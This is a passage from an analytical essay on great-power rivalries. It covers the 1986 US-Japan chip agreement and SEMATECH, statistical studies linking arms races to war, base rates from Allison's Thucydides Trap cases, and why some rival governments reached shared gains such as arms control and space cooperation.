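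The foreign share of Japan's semiconductor market reached 20.2 per cent in the last quarter of 1992, to general surprise. Irwin credits pressure from MITI and a larger American sales presence in Japan, and finds little evidence that Japanese buyers had simply moved towards products in which American firms were strong. The share slipped to about 18 per cent in 1993, and the United States asked for emergency talks.

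The agreement expired on 31 July 1996, according to Wikipedia's *1986 U.S.–Japan Semiconductor Agreement*. By then the American economy was growing quickly while Japan's was not. *Demanding Results* (Kunkel, 2001), a thesis on American trade policy, attributes the decline of numerical targets to this change and to firm Japanese opposition. The two industries replaced the agreement with regular talks in a World Semiconductor Council, which first met in 1997 and also included European and South Korean producers.

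American and Japanese chip companies were working together well before their governments stopped quarrelling. Andrew Dick, an economist who commented on Irwin's chapter, pointed out that American chip firms had 52 research, technology and production agreements with Japanese competitors during the 1986 talks. That August, Motorola bought unfinished DRAMs from Toshiba and assembled them in Malaysia, which avoided the agreement's price floors. The two companies then built a joint factory in Japan, where Toshiba contributed memory technology and Motorola contributed microprocessors. Irwin credits the agreement with encouraging more such ventures. Both sides gained from them because each company got technology it lacked, though some of the ventures began as ways round the agreement.

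### SEMATECH

In 1987 fourteen companies with about 80 per cent of the American chip industry formed SEMATECH, short for semiconductor manufacturing technology, a consortium modelled on Japan's VLSI project. The Defense Department had received a report warning that the weakening of American chip makers could be a security problem, and it paid almost half of SEMATECH's budget of about $200 million a year. Members contributed 1 per cent of their chip sales, up to $15 million, and lent engineers to a laboratory in Austin, Texas. SEMATECH turned away a Japanese-owned applicant in 1988.

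Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested whether SEMATECH made its members do more research or let them do it more cheaply. They compared research spending as a share of sales at 71 American chip firms, six of them members, between 1970 and 1993, controlling for each firm's usual level and industry-wide swings. Membership lowered the share by about 1.4 percentage points. In 1991 members spent 10.6 per cent of their $20.7 billion in sales on research. Without SEMATECH they would have spent about 12 per cent, or some $300 million more, equal to 9 per cent of the industry's research budget.

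A fall in research spending can be a gain if it comes from firms avoiding duplicate work. If fourteen firms would each have spent a dollar testing the same machine, one joint test saves $13 and they all learn as much. But companies that save money this way have a reason to fund the consortium themselves, so Irwin and Klenow did not think the savings alone justified a subsidy.

Using some of the same data, Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, could not reproduce many of the results. The published paper had swapped two sets of figures, and one reported fall of 1.04 percentage points became 0.01, though a weighted estimate of 1.53 points held up. When they added firms and extended the period to 1998, most estimates still pointed to lower spending, but with very wide margins of error. They also challenged the reasoning about subsidies. Joint work on early steps can make a company's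 own follow-up project profitable, so sharing may increase research, and a project can be worth more to society than to the firms that pay for it. The $300 million figure is therefore best read as a sign of the effect's direction, not its size.

SEMATECH's members provide better evidence in its favor. Intel believed that better production had saved it $200-300 million, compared with annual contributions of about $17 million. When federal funding ended in fiscal 1996, after about eight years, the companies kept contributing, and put in more than they had before. Kenneth Flamm also links the consortium's planning to faster chip improvement from the mid-1990s (Flamm, in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*).

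Three members had left by 1993, however, complaining that SEMATECH had drifted towards giving grants to equipment makers. *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, a review by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts among SEMATECH's failures a $75 million investment in GCA, an American maker of lithography machines that closed anyway. Negrine and colleagues call SEMATECH a notable success and credit its first head, Robert Noyce of Intel, with ending the government funding, but that funding continued for several years after his death. The members' continued payments show that they found the consortium useful, but not that it revived the American industry, which also benefited from a cheaper dollar and its move into microprocessors.

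The consortium dropped its American-only membership rule in the mid-1990s, and by the early 2000s five of its thirteen members were foreign. Japanese companies modelled new research consortia on it. Each country had by then copied the other's way of organising research, a spillover that neither government had planned.

### How the alliance held the dispute in check

The United States needed its bases in Japan to face the Soviet Union. Before a summit in January 1985, Reagan's advisers broadly supported asking Japan for numerical targets on manufactured imports. They dropped the idea after the secretaries of state and defence reminded the president of wider American interests. The State Department and the National Security Council were also reluctant to brand Japan an unfair trader over chips. When the government imposed tariffs, it settled on $300 million, after the Commerce Department had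 floated $1 billion, and chose goods that buyers could mostly get elsewhere. It lifted the first $51 million of the tariffs just before a summit of the leading industrial countries.

This restraint depended on particular people. Senator Alan Cranston of California got the chip makers a meeting with Secretary of State George Shultz, and their market-share charts impressed him. After that the State Department defended Japan less. In May 1986 the House of Representatives voted 408 to 5 for action if talks failed. In June an American negotiator told the Japanese that the cabinet was ready to retaliate, which seems to have been a bluff.

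Japan had few ways to answer such pressure. It relied on American forces for defence and on American customers for much of its trade, so a wider quarrel would have hurt it far more than a bad agreement on chips. In 1989 the politician Shintaro Ishihara suggested that Japan could upset the military balance by selling its chips to Moscow instead of Washington. Japan belonged to CoCom, the Western system of export controls, and its government did not take up the idea. Washington could benefit from this dependence without threatening the alliance, and the direct pressure came from trade law and Congress.

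The alliance did not remove concern about which country gained more. American officials worried that U.S. weapons would depend on foreign chips, and in March 1987 Fujitsu dropped its bid for the American chip maker Fairchild after objections in Washington. But neither country expected the other to use a lead in memory chips to attack it, and the worst either feared was losing an industry.

### The balance of gains and losses

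| Group | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| US chip makers | High DRAM profits for Texas Instruments and Micron; more sales in Japan | Most had left DRAMs and did not return |
| Japanese chip makers | Large profits in the late 1980s | Tariffs on their other products; stronger Korean rivals |
| Chip users | Japanese electronics firms bought chips without the floor | American and European computer makers paid more |
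| Third countries | Korean firms entered at high prices | European governments faced a deal made without them |

Irwin reports a rough estimate by two other economists of some of the agreement's effects. They found that it was worth $260 million to American chip makers and $835 million to foreign ones, and cost buyers $1.2 billion. On these figures, the United States lost about $940 million and the world as a whole lost about $105 million. The estimate leaves out the increase in American sales in Japan, which would be a real benefit if Baldwin is right about the Japanese market.

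The realistic alternative to the price floor in July 1986 was dumping duties, which would also have raised American prices. The American treasury would have collected the money from duties, but under the floor Japanese companies kept it. This helps explain why the Japanese government, which gave way on most points, still got a bargain that suited its industry. The floor did spare American computer makers one disadvantage, because duties would have left their European competitors free to buy cheaper chips. The negotiated floor benefited chip makers in both countries at their customers' expense.

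The Japanese gain did not last. Japanese firms had about half of world chip sales in the late 1980s, and their share has since fallen below 10 per cent. Negrine and colleagues argue that the agreement contributed by making Japanese DRAMs less competitive, which let South Korean firms undercut them. High prices can raise a producer's profits for a few years, as they did in 1988, while also attracting new competitors. Negrine and colleagues also point to the rise of the yen after 1985 and Japanese companies' slow response when the industry split into firms that design chips and firms that manufacture them for others. Those companies had ample money to adapt in 1988, so the agreement probably explains less of the decline than their later choices do.

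American firms moved into microprocessors, where designs differ and profits were higher. Irwin thinks the agreement had little to do with this, but Japanese competition did push them to move. Buyers everywhere also had cheaper memory until 1986. Japan is now paying to rebuild its chip industry with foreign help. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes chips at Kumamoto with Sony and the car-parts maker Denso, and Rapidus, a Japanese start-up in Hokkaido, is trying to make the most advanced chips with technology from IBM.

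## What studies of many rivalries found about arms races and war

The United States and Japan never came close to war over memory chips, while Britain and Germany went to war soon after Britain won their naval race. Two cases can't show how often such contests end in war. Since the 1970s, political scientists have tried to find out by counting cases, mostly arms races, because there are long records of military spending and wars.

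Two theories make opposite predictions about whether arms races lead to war. Deterrence theory, summed up by the Roman maxim "if you want peace, prepare for war," holds that weapons prevent attacks because an attacker would lose too much. Fearon's model, in which two states arm until neither can win, has a similar logic. Conflict spiral theory holds that each side's weapons frighten the other side and strengthen its hardliners, until leaders can no longer back out of a quarrel they might have settled earlier.

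### Counting disputes that became wars

Michael Wallace started the statistical argument with *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), a study of 99 serious disputes between major powers. He fitted a smooth curve to each country's military spending to estimate how fast it was growing before the dispute, then multiplied the two countries' growth rates and treated a high product as an arms race. War followed in 23 of the 28 disputes that came after an arms race, and in only 3 of the other 71. Wallace concluded that arms races were at least an early warning of war, and applied the finding to the debate over SALT II, a treaty to limit American and Soviet nuclear weapons.

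Critics disputed nearly every step of Wallace's analysis. Wallace never published his index, and Paul Diehl could not replicate it, according to Miller (2025), a political scientist's teaching post that reproduces the main tables in the debate. The index could also count one country's build-up as a race, because it multiplied the two states' rates of spending growth. Growth of 20 per cent a year in one state and 5 per cent in the other gives the same product as 10 per cent in both.

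The larger problem was that most of Wallace's evidence came from the two world wars. He split them into pairs of countries and counted each pair separately. In August 1914 Germany and Austria-Hungary went to war with Russia, France and Britain, which makes six pairs from one war. Studies of this kind count the dreadnought race as a data point, but it isn't independent of the land arms races that preceded the same war. Wallace even counted the Soviet Union's war with Japan in 1945, which began in the last weeks of World War II.

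In Diehl's count, published in 1983, war followed 3 of the 13 disputes that involved an arms race and 9 of the 73 that did not. That gap could easily arise by chance, but 13 cases may also have been too few to reveal a real increase in the risk of war.

Susan Sample tried to settle the matter by testing the rival measures of arms races on the rival lists of disputes. In one test, which applied Diehl's index to 257 disputes, 14 of the 53 disputes that followed an arms race led to war, compared with 17 of the 204 that did not. If arms races made no difference, about 6.4 of the 31 wars (31 × 53 ÷ 257) would have followed one, and the chance of a gap this large would be about 3 in 10,000. *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (Sample 1997) reports a significant link whichever measure and list she used, and removing the disputed world war pairs changed little.

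Miller also repeated the count with newer data on 2,324 confrontations between strategic rivals, states whose leaders saw each other as enemies. He counted a confrontation as a war if at least 1,000 people died in it.

| Count | Wars after a mutual build-up | Wars without one | Ratio of the two rates | Share of all wars without a build-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 19 | 3 of 26 |
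| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) | 1.9 | 9 of 12 |
| Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 3.2 | 17 of 31 |
| Miller, 2025 | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) | 2.6 | 180 of 200 |

Wallace's figure is an outlier. The other three counts put the risk of war after a mutual build-up at between a fifth and just over a quarter, two or three times the usual risk. Most wars in those three counts began without an arms race. Lewis Fry Richardson, the British mathematician who pioneered this research, had similarly found that historians mentioned an arms race before only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929.

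Even Miller's large sample includes repeated confrontations between the same countries, so it contains fewer independent cases than its size suggests. The United States and Cuba alone account for seven confrontations between 1960 and 1986. Miller also warns that his measure of build-ups is unfinished.

### What a list of disputes leaves out

All four counts start from disputes, so they would miss an arms race's successes, the cases where it frightened two rivals into avoiding confrontation altogether. This selection effect distorts the results.

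Suppose there are 200 pairs of rivals and half are in arms races. Of the 100 pairs that aren't, 40 get into a dispute and 4 of those disputes become wars. The racing pairs are more cautious, so only 20 get into a dispute, and 3 of those disputes become wars. A researcher who looks only at disputes finds that 15 per cent of those with an arms race became wars, compared with 10 per cent of those without. Arms races then look dangerous, although the racing pairs had fewer wars.

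Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, avoided this problem by identifying arms races among strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993 without looking at whether a dispute followed. They could then test whether races prevented disputes, and found that races made both disputes and wars more likely. They also found no support for deterrence when they modelled entry into a dispute and escalation to war as separate processes. This is the best evidence in the debate that arms races do not keep the peace, though the study covers only conventional weapons.

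### Cause or symptom

Two countries that hate each other are likely both to buy weapons and to fight, so the weapons may not cause the war. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, answered Sample by asking for tests of whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. Comparing rivals only with other rivals, as Gibler and his colleagues did, removes part of the problem, but some rivalries are much more hostile than others.

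In 2011 Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl found that an arms race was associated with a higher risk of war only when it occurred late in a rivalry. Arms races may make war more likely only after earlier crises have exhausted the diplomatic alternatives. Rivals may also race late because they already expect to fight, in which case the race is a result of that expectation rather than a cause of war. Either explanation weakens the claim that any arms race leads to war.

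Spending figures cannot show why a government bought its weapons, so many researchers now speak of "mutual military build-ups" and reserve "arms race" for cases in which each side was responding to the other. Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou describe how the Ottoman government ordered two dreadnoughts after the Greek navy beat its own in the First Balkan War of 1912-13. Greece ordered ships too, but the Ottoman ones were due first, so the Greek prime minister and chief of staff seriously considered attacking before they arrived. Then the First World War began and Britain seized the Ottoman ships. A statistical study would record at most a build-up and no war, and would not show how close the build-up had come to causing one.

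Some counts list no build-up in the rivalry between Greece and the Ottoman Empire, later Turkey, although the two sides fought four wars. Measures that disagree this much about one well-documented rivalry probably misclassify other rivalries.

### What changed after 1945

Sample's later work found that arms races between major powers raised the risk of war only before 1945. *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (Sample 2002) extended the test to minor states. According to Nioutsikos and his co-authors, the difference between the periods before and after 1945 remained, and races between a major and a minor power had little connection with war in either period.

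Nuclear weapons are the obvious explanation, but a threat to use them over a minor issue is hard to believe, because a government that launched a nuclear strike on a rival able to strike back would be destroying itself. Two nuclear powers could therefore agree to fight with conventional weapons only. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* argues that they are deterred by the risk that any such war might become nuclear by accident.

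Memories of the Second World War may also have discouraged another, and both superpowers had reason to be content with the borders it left them. Researchers can't separate these causes with statistics. They also can't learn much this way about arms races between major powers after 1945, because those powers have rarely fought each other.

The peace may also be partly luck. Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, argued that it was too short to prove a trend, and Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?* suggests waiting until 150 years after the last major war to judge. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. If wars on the scale of the world wars came at random about twice a century, the chance of an 80-year gap would be about 20 per cent, and the chance of a 150-year gap would be about 5 per cent, the usual threshold for ruling out luck.

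### Allison's sixteen power transitions

Graham Allison of Harvard University studied a different kind of rivalry, in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. He called the danger "Thucydides's Trap", after the Greek historian who wrote that the rise of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta had made war inevitable. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists sixteen cases over five centuries and classifies twelve as ending in war.

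The four peaceful cases are Spain's challenge to Portugal in the late fifteenth century, the United States overtaking Britain in the early twentieth, the Cold War, and Germany's rise in Europe since the 1990s. Spain and Portugal came close to fighting over Columbus's discoveries. In 1494 they agreed on a line through the Atlantic that divided the new lands between them, and the agreement lasted. Both crowns gained at the expense of the people who lived in those lands.

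The Belfer Center defines war as a conflict that kills at least 1,000 people a year. Its *Resources and Methodology* page claims that the project avoids the usual problems of selection bias by covering every case since 1500. Whether it does depends on who decides what counts as a case, since the project relied on historians' judgements and had no agreed measure of national power.

Allison's list of cases has changed over time. *Destined for War* (MacDougall 2017), a review of Allison's book, notes that he cited 11 wars in 15 cases before he cited 12 in 16. He also replaced one peaceful case with another between a 2015 article and the 2017 book. The project's website listed another 14 candidates, seven of which ended in war. Adding all of them would lower the share of wars from 75 per cent to 63 per cent, or 19 of 30.

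Steve Chan, a political scientist, criticizes Allison's choice of cases in *Thucydides' Trap* (2019), a commentary for RSIS, a research school in Singapore. Chan notes that Allison includes Sweden's challenge to the Hapsburgs in the seventeenth century but leaves out Prussia's war with Austria in 1866. Allison also includes Germany's peaceful overtaking of Britain and France, but not the later cases in which Japan and then China overtook the same two countries. The omitted cases include both wars and peaceful transitions, but the recent peaceful ones are the most relevant to a forecast.

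Chan also objects that the list has no comparison group. Allison leaves out the many wars that dominant states fought against weak or declining ones, so his cases can't show that a change of leadership makes war more likely than other distributions of power do. Causation can also run the other way, because wars strengthen some states and ruin others.

*Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020) includes conflicting views on how much of the theory survives. Tadeusz Kugler complains that Allison rebranded "near seventy years of research" on power transitions, which began with the political scientist A. F. K. Organski in 1958. Chan worries that leaders who believe in the trap may act on it and bring the war about. Allison does not think war between the United States and China is inevitable. He put the complaint that his data set is too small in an appendix called "Seven Straw Men".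 Hanania, in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, takes this as an acknowledgement that the work might not survive statistical scrutiny.

In 2025, graduate students and faculty at New York University recounted the cases and identified 21. They dropped three that they considered dynastic or religious quarrels and found war in 12 of the remaining 18. Neither their list nor Allison's includes a war in its most recent period, but each has only two cases from that period.

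### Base rates and Laplace's rule

A forecaster can use such lists to estimate a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a set of similar past cases, called the reference class. The base rate of peace on Allison's list is 4 in 16, or 25 per cent.

Small samples make raw frequencies unreliable. Two peaceful cases out of two would give a base rate of 100 per cent, and nobody should be certain after two cases. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a correction. If an outcome occurred *s* times in *n* cases, the estimated chance that it will occur next time is:

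(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

The rule starts by treating every long-run frequency from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It then weights each frequency by how probable it makes the observed cases and takes the average. After two peaceful cases out of two, a frequency *p* gets the weight *p*², and the average is (1/4) ÷ (1/3), or 3/4. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record gives the same result, three successes in four cases.

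Four of the 16 rivalries on Allison's list were peaceful. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one peaceful case and one war to the count, puts the chance of peace at 5/18, or about 28 per cent. But only two of the cases, the Cold War and the rise of Germany since the 1990s, are from the nuclear age, and both were peaceful. Applying the rule to those two alone gives 3/4, or 75 per cent.

| Reference class | Peaceful cases | Laplace's estimate of peace |
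|---|---|---|
| Allison's full list | 4 of 16 | 28% |
| The same, without two dynastic or religious cases | 4 of 14 | 31% |
| NYU recount | 6 of 18 | 35% |
| Allison's list plus the 14 candidates | 11 of 30 | 38% |
| The Cold War alone | 1 of 1 | 67% |
| Allison's nuclear-age cases | 2 of 2 | 75% |
| The same, plus the rises of Japan and China that Chan mentions | 4 of 4 | 83% |

Restricting the cases to the nuclear age moves the estimate by almost fifty points, compared with about ten for changing the list of cases within the full five centuries. The nuclear-age figure depends mostly on the starting assumption in Laplace's rule, which gives a 50 per cent chance of war before any cases are counted. After two peaceful cases, the rule still gives a one-in-eight chance that war is the more common outcome.

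The two nuclear-age cases are also weak evidence. Britain, France and Germany were allies in the 1990s, and Allison's file lists that case as still in progress, so its peaceful result is provisional. The Cold War counts as peaceful because the superpowers never fought each other directly, despite the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. American and Chinese troops did fight each other in Korea, but that war is not on Allison's list because, as Chan points out, nobody was then talking about China overtaking the United States. A forecaster who cared about wars between large powers since 1945, whatever the cause, would have to include it. With one war and two peaceful cases, the estimated chance of peace falls to 3/5.

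There is no formula for choosing among these classes. The nuclear-age cases deserve more weight in a forecast about two nuclear powers, because a war between them would be far more destructive than any in the earlier centuries Allison covers. But an estimate based on those cases is very uncertain. Laplace's rule also treats the cases as independent, but the Hapsburgs alone appear in three consecutive cases on Allison's list.

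### Peace is not the same as shared gains

All of these studies measure whether rivals went to war. A rivalry can stay peaceful and still waste both sides' money or leave one side worse off. The studies code the whole Cold War as "no war", including the rescue satellites, the duplicated research of the space race and the Soviet lag in computers. The 28 per cent and 75 per cent figures therefore estimate the chance of avoiding war, and the chance that two rivals share gains could be higher or lower than either.

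The studies of arms races also measure military spending. Contests over civilian technology have little effect on defence budgets, so the rivalries over dyes, wireless and memory chips would not count as races. A successful limit on weapons would at best appear as a stretch of years without a build-up, and the data would look the same if two states had lost interest in competing.

MacDougall suggests recording other outcomes, such as whether each power achieved its main aims. The war of 1870 between France and Prussia counts as a failure on Allison's list, but it helped Prussia unify Germany. Counting the cases in which both powers achieved their aims would give something closer to a base rate of shared gains. The NYU team proposes measuring the quality of relations between the two states instead of whether they went to war.

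The Peace Scale, a data set that covers 1900 to 2015, places each pair of states in one of five grades: severe rivalry, lesser rivalry, negative peace, warm peace and security community. Nioutsikos and colleagues write that Greece and Turkey were severe rivals until 1925, reached negative peace by 1934, and have been severe rivals again since 1957. The scale can therefore record improvements that did not last, which a count of wars would miss.

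However, it gives each relationship a single grade per year, so it misses individual arrangements that work inside a bad relationship, as the rescue satellites did. Finding a base rate for such arrangements would require sampling whole issue areas, as Fearon suggests.

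## What separated the rivalries that produced shared gains from those that did not

In March 1912 the German chancellor rejected Britain's offer on naval relations. In July both countries signed a convention requiring ships to exchange wireless messages whatever equipment they carried. The two governments failed at one negotiation and succeeded at the other within four months, though their trade and mutual suspicions had not changed. Other rivalries had equally mixed results, so it makes more sense to compare episodes than whole rivalries.

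| Episode | Who gained, compared with what | What the rivals agreed | Cost | How it ended | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo-German naval race, 1898-1914 | Shipyards, compared with no race | Nothing on ships | Heavy spending on both sides | Britain won the race; war followed | Mutual waste, then conflict |
| Five-power naval treaty, 1922-36 | Taxpayers, compared with a new race | Tonnage limits, building pause | 1.6 million tons of ships | Japan withdrew | Shared gain |
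| Anglo-German dye trade, to 1914 | British mills and German firms, compared with British-made dyes | Nothing | British dye makers, Indian indigo growers | War stopped it | Shared gain until the war |
| Wireless at sea, 1903-14 | Shipowners, crews and Telefunken, compared with a closed network | Duty to exchange messages | Marconi's power to exclude rivals | War interrupted it | Shared gain |
| Wireless networks on land, 1908-14 | Britain, once war came | Nothing | Germany's overseas stations | Allied troops seized or destroyed them | Conflict |
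| Moon race, 1957-69 | United States, in prestige | Nothing | $25 billion for Apollo; lives; a failed Soviet rocket | Americans landed first | One-sided gain |
| Joint space projects, 1962-75 | Few people at the time | Data exchanges, one joint flight | $250 million for the American share of the flight | No second flight | Mutual waste at first |
| Space treaties, 1967-68 | Both, compared with nuclear weapons in orbit | Ban on those weapons; help for astronauts | Little | Still in force | Shared gain |
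| Rescue satellites, from 1979 | People in distress, compared with separate systems | Shared receivers | Modest | Still running | Shared gain |
| Mir and the space station, from 1993 | Both, compared with no joint station | Joint flights and station | Years of dependence on each other | Still running | Shared gain |
| Idea of weapon locks, 1962-63 | Both, compared with later Soviet locks | Nothing | Almost none | Moscow built its own | Shared gain |
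| US-Russia warhead safety, from 1994 | Both, compared with less secure weapons | Exchange of methods | Some disclosure | Exchange ended | Shared gain |
| US-China warhead safety, 1990-99 | Nobody clearly | Nothing | A safer Chinese arsenal, forgone | Cox report ended contact | Mutual waste |
| US-China nuclear materials, 1994-2016 | Both, compared with weaker security | Demonstrations, training centre | Little | Official work stalled | Shared gain |
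| US-Soviet computing, 1950-91 | Soviet Union, in software | A few exchanges | A growing Soviet lag | Soviet collapse | One-sided gain |
| East-West systems institute, from 1972 | Governments that used its research | Joint institute | Little | Outlasted the Cold War | Shared gain |
| US-Japan chip agreement, 1986-96 | Japanese chip makers, compared with import duties | Price floor, sales target | About $1.2 billion for buyers | Expired | One-sided gain |
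| US-Japan chip ventures, 1980s | Firms in both countries, compared with working alone | Company contracts | Little | Governments settled later | Shared gain |

Eleven of the eighteen episodes ended in shared gains, but that is not a success rate, because the table gives each signed agreement its own row and leaves out the many subjects on which two governments never spoke. Negotiation produced eight of the gains, trade produced two (in dyes and in the chip ventures), and the lock idea was a spillover. The space station and the exchange on Russian warheads came after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when Russia was hardly a rival.

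Five of the six rivalries included both a shared gain and a failure. The exception is the Anglo-German naval race, which had no shared gain because the 1922 naval treaty did not include Germany. When the same rivals held several talks in the same period, trade, alliances and general hostility were much the same for all of them, so these factors can't explain on their own why some talks worked and others did not.

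### Trade and third parties

Economic interdependence explains the gains in dyes and chips almost by definition, but it doesn't reliably predict when rivals will agree. Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers but could not agree to limit battleships, while the United States and the Soviet Union traded little and still agreed on rules for space. *Stabilizing Great-Power Rivalries* (Mazarr, Charap and colleagues, 2021), a study for the US Army, listed 39 rivalries between 1816 and 2010. It found that five of the six finished rivalries with substantial trade had led to war, although it lacked trade data for about a third of the list.

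Third parties helped more often. Twenty-six countries attended the Berlin wireless conference of 1906, and Canada and France joined the rescue satellites. The systems institute kept its American members because a private academy took over when the Reagan administration stopped paying. A government that won't deal with its rival alone can sometimes work with a group that includes that rival, which is how the United States and China still share the rescue system.

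The exchange on Russian warheads involved only two countries and worked. The US and Japan were allies, but their chip agreement cost American buyers more than it earned American chip makers. Countries outside a deal can also block it. Britain could not promise Germany neutrality partly because of what France and Russia would think.

*Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* examines 22 cases since the First World War for combinations of conditions that lead to success or failure. Agreements were more likely to fail when they limited the national forces of great-power rivals, or when such rivals did not delegate tasks to a separate body. This pattern fits the rescue satellites and the wireless conventions better than the 1922 naval treaty, in which five rivals limited their own navies without such a body.

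### A danger that both sides feared

Most of the negotiated gains dealt with something neither side wanted, such as a shipwreck, a stranded crew, stolen plutonium or, in 1922, the cost of another naval building race. The United States shared the idea of locks on nuclear weapons with Moscow because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans.

China is the clearest case against this explanation, because Washington refused to discuss warhead safety even after Siegfried Hecker's team had found reason to worry about Chinese warheads. The wireless convention also owed more to commerce than to danger, since governments had accepted the duty to exchange messages before the *Titanic* sank.

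Shared gains also depended partly on whether one side could use the danger to pressure the other. Many people in Britain and Germany feared a war in 1912, but Tirpitz wanted British leaders to fear the German fleet because that fear gave him leverage. By contrast, neither side could gain leverage from the loss of a fishing boat. Similarly, American and Chinese experts resumed joint work on preventing the theft of nuclear material a few years after the Cox report, but their governments never began joint work on warheads.

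### What an agreement would expose

Jeffrey Ding's argument that simple safety devices are easier to share fits the lock idea of 1962. It also fits the Apollo-Soyuz docking ring, since each side had to describe only the parts that met. The space station and the Russian warhead exchange count against it because both involved complex technology. China may be another counterexample. Danny Stillman of Los Alamos said that Chinese scientists asked in the early 1990s for help with an older generation of locks, and they got none. If so, Washington refused to share even the simpler technology.

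Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer a more general theory of why rivals arm against each other when an agreement could give them the same outcome for less money. A state could let in enough inspectors to prove it is complying, so fear of cheating can't fully explain the lack of agreement. But inspectors also see things that would help their own side in a war. An agreement therefore has to reveal enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that it puts the inspected state at risk.

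If the rivals can watch each other from outside, they can do without inspectors. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, such a deal holds if:

[p + d(1 − p)] × S ≥ pG − k

Here *p* is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and *d* is the chance that the rival notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value of the deal, which the cheat would lose, *G* is what the cheat would gain by being armed, and *k* is the cost of trying. Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1. If *p* is 10 per cent, the temptation on the right-hand side is 5, and the rival must notice at least 44 per cent of unfinished attempts. If *p* is 5 per cent, the temptation falls to 2, and noticing 16 per cent is enough. Weapons that take a long time to build have a lower *p*, so they are easier to limit even when spies are no better at finding them.

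The Washington conference of 1921-22 limited battleships, which were slow to build and hard to hide. It also discussed armies and aircraft, but agreed no limits on them. Factories could switch from civil to military aircraft, and trained conscripts could return to the army at short notice. Inspections could have worked, and the French and British believed that those imposed on Germany after 1919 had. But British officials feared that inspectors would discover how small Britain's military stocks were, and that France would then stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a related difficulty: states do not want to lose valuable civilian uses of a technology when they limit its military ones.

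During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union found a way to verify an arms ban while protecting the designs of other weapons. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere" to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. By 1987 the two sides had settled for narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

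Being able to see what a rival is doing helps two governments keep a bargain only if both want one. Coe and Vaynman predict a deal wherever rivals can see enough from outside, but their cases start after 1918 and so leave out the Anglo-German naval race. German shipyards were about as easy to watch in 1912 as Japanese ones in 1921, and Churchill's proposed naval holiday needed no inspectors, yet Germany refused it. Tirpitz, unlike Katō Tomosaburō, still thought he could gain from the race.

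Excluding the chip agreement, eleven rows involve an agreement or serious talks about one. Eight required little disclosure of secrets, and six of them ended in shared gains. The other three required much more disclosure: the space station, the warhead talks with Russia, and the warhead talks with China. The two with Russia succeeded. The success rates of the two groups are too similar to distinguish them, but both successes with high disclosure came after the Soviet collapse.

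### Leaders and their opponents

Some agreements needed leaders who could overcome opposition at home. Katō accepted the 1922 ratio against the wishes of part of his navy, and the British government defeated Sassoon's motion against the wireless convention. But the Kaiser could have overruled Tirpitz and backed him instead. Soviet leaders had no independent parliament to persuade, yet they never officially answered Kennedy's offer of a joint Moon flight. Domestic opposition does more to explain failures, such as the ban on joint lunar spending that Congress passed in 1963 and the end of the Chinese laboratory visits in 1999. Few people cared enough about the rescue satellites to oppose them.

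Political scientists disagree about whether a government's strength at home helps. Mazarr and colleagues argue that rivalries are more stable when domestic groups are divided about the rival, because leaders then struggle to win support for drastic steps. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that upheaval in one country can make a deal possible. A government that is 90 per cent sure its rival would cheat sees no point in negotiating. If a change of leaders lowers that to 50 per cent, an agreement with strict monitoring may be worth the risk. A government that has begun to doubt a partner it used to trust may also want a formal agreement, but with lighter checks.

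Vaynman's main example is the 1987 missile treaty. American officials were unsure whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, and Soviet advisers had noted how much scandal and election losses had weakened Reagan. The space station also fits Vaynman's argument, since it followed the Soviet collapse. But Russia in 1993 was also poor and friendly, so money may have mattered more than uncertainty.

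### Did better relations come first?

Relations were often poor when governments made agreements that revealed little to their rivals. Governments signed the first wireless convention in 1906, and Mazarr and colleagues date the hardening of Europe's alliance blocs from 1905. McNaughton publicly described the weapon locks two months after the Cuban missile crisis. The space treaties came during the Vietnam War, and the rescue satellite agreement came a month before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Projects that put crews or weapons scientists to work in each other's facilities came after relations had begun to thaw, such as Apollo-Soyuz in the 1970s and the space station and warhead exchanges in the 1990s.

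Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, likewise find that states have signed arms agreements both when relations were good and when they were bad. They contrast the 1972 limits on nuclear missiles, signed during détente, with the 1987 missile treaty, which they say came amid tension. The 1987 example is less clear than they suggest, because Reagan and Gorbachev had already met twice by then. Their point about cheating is stronger, since the Soviet Union was breaking two earlier arms agreements during the talks that led to the 1987 treaty.

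None of the episodes clearly made two rivals friendlier. The wireless convention did not prevent war in 1914, and the space station did not prevent the invasion of Ukraine. Whether official cooperation continues can also depend on political relations. NTI and its Chinese partners have held unofficial talks on nuclear security several times since 2018, while official work has stalled.

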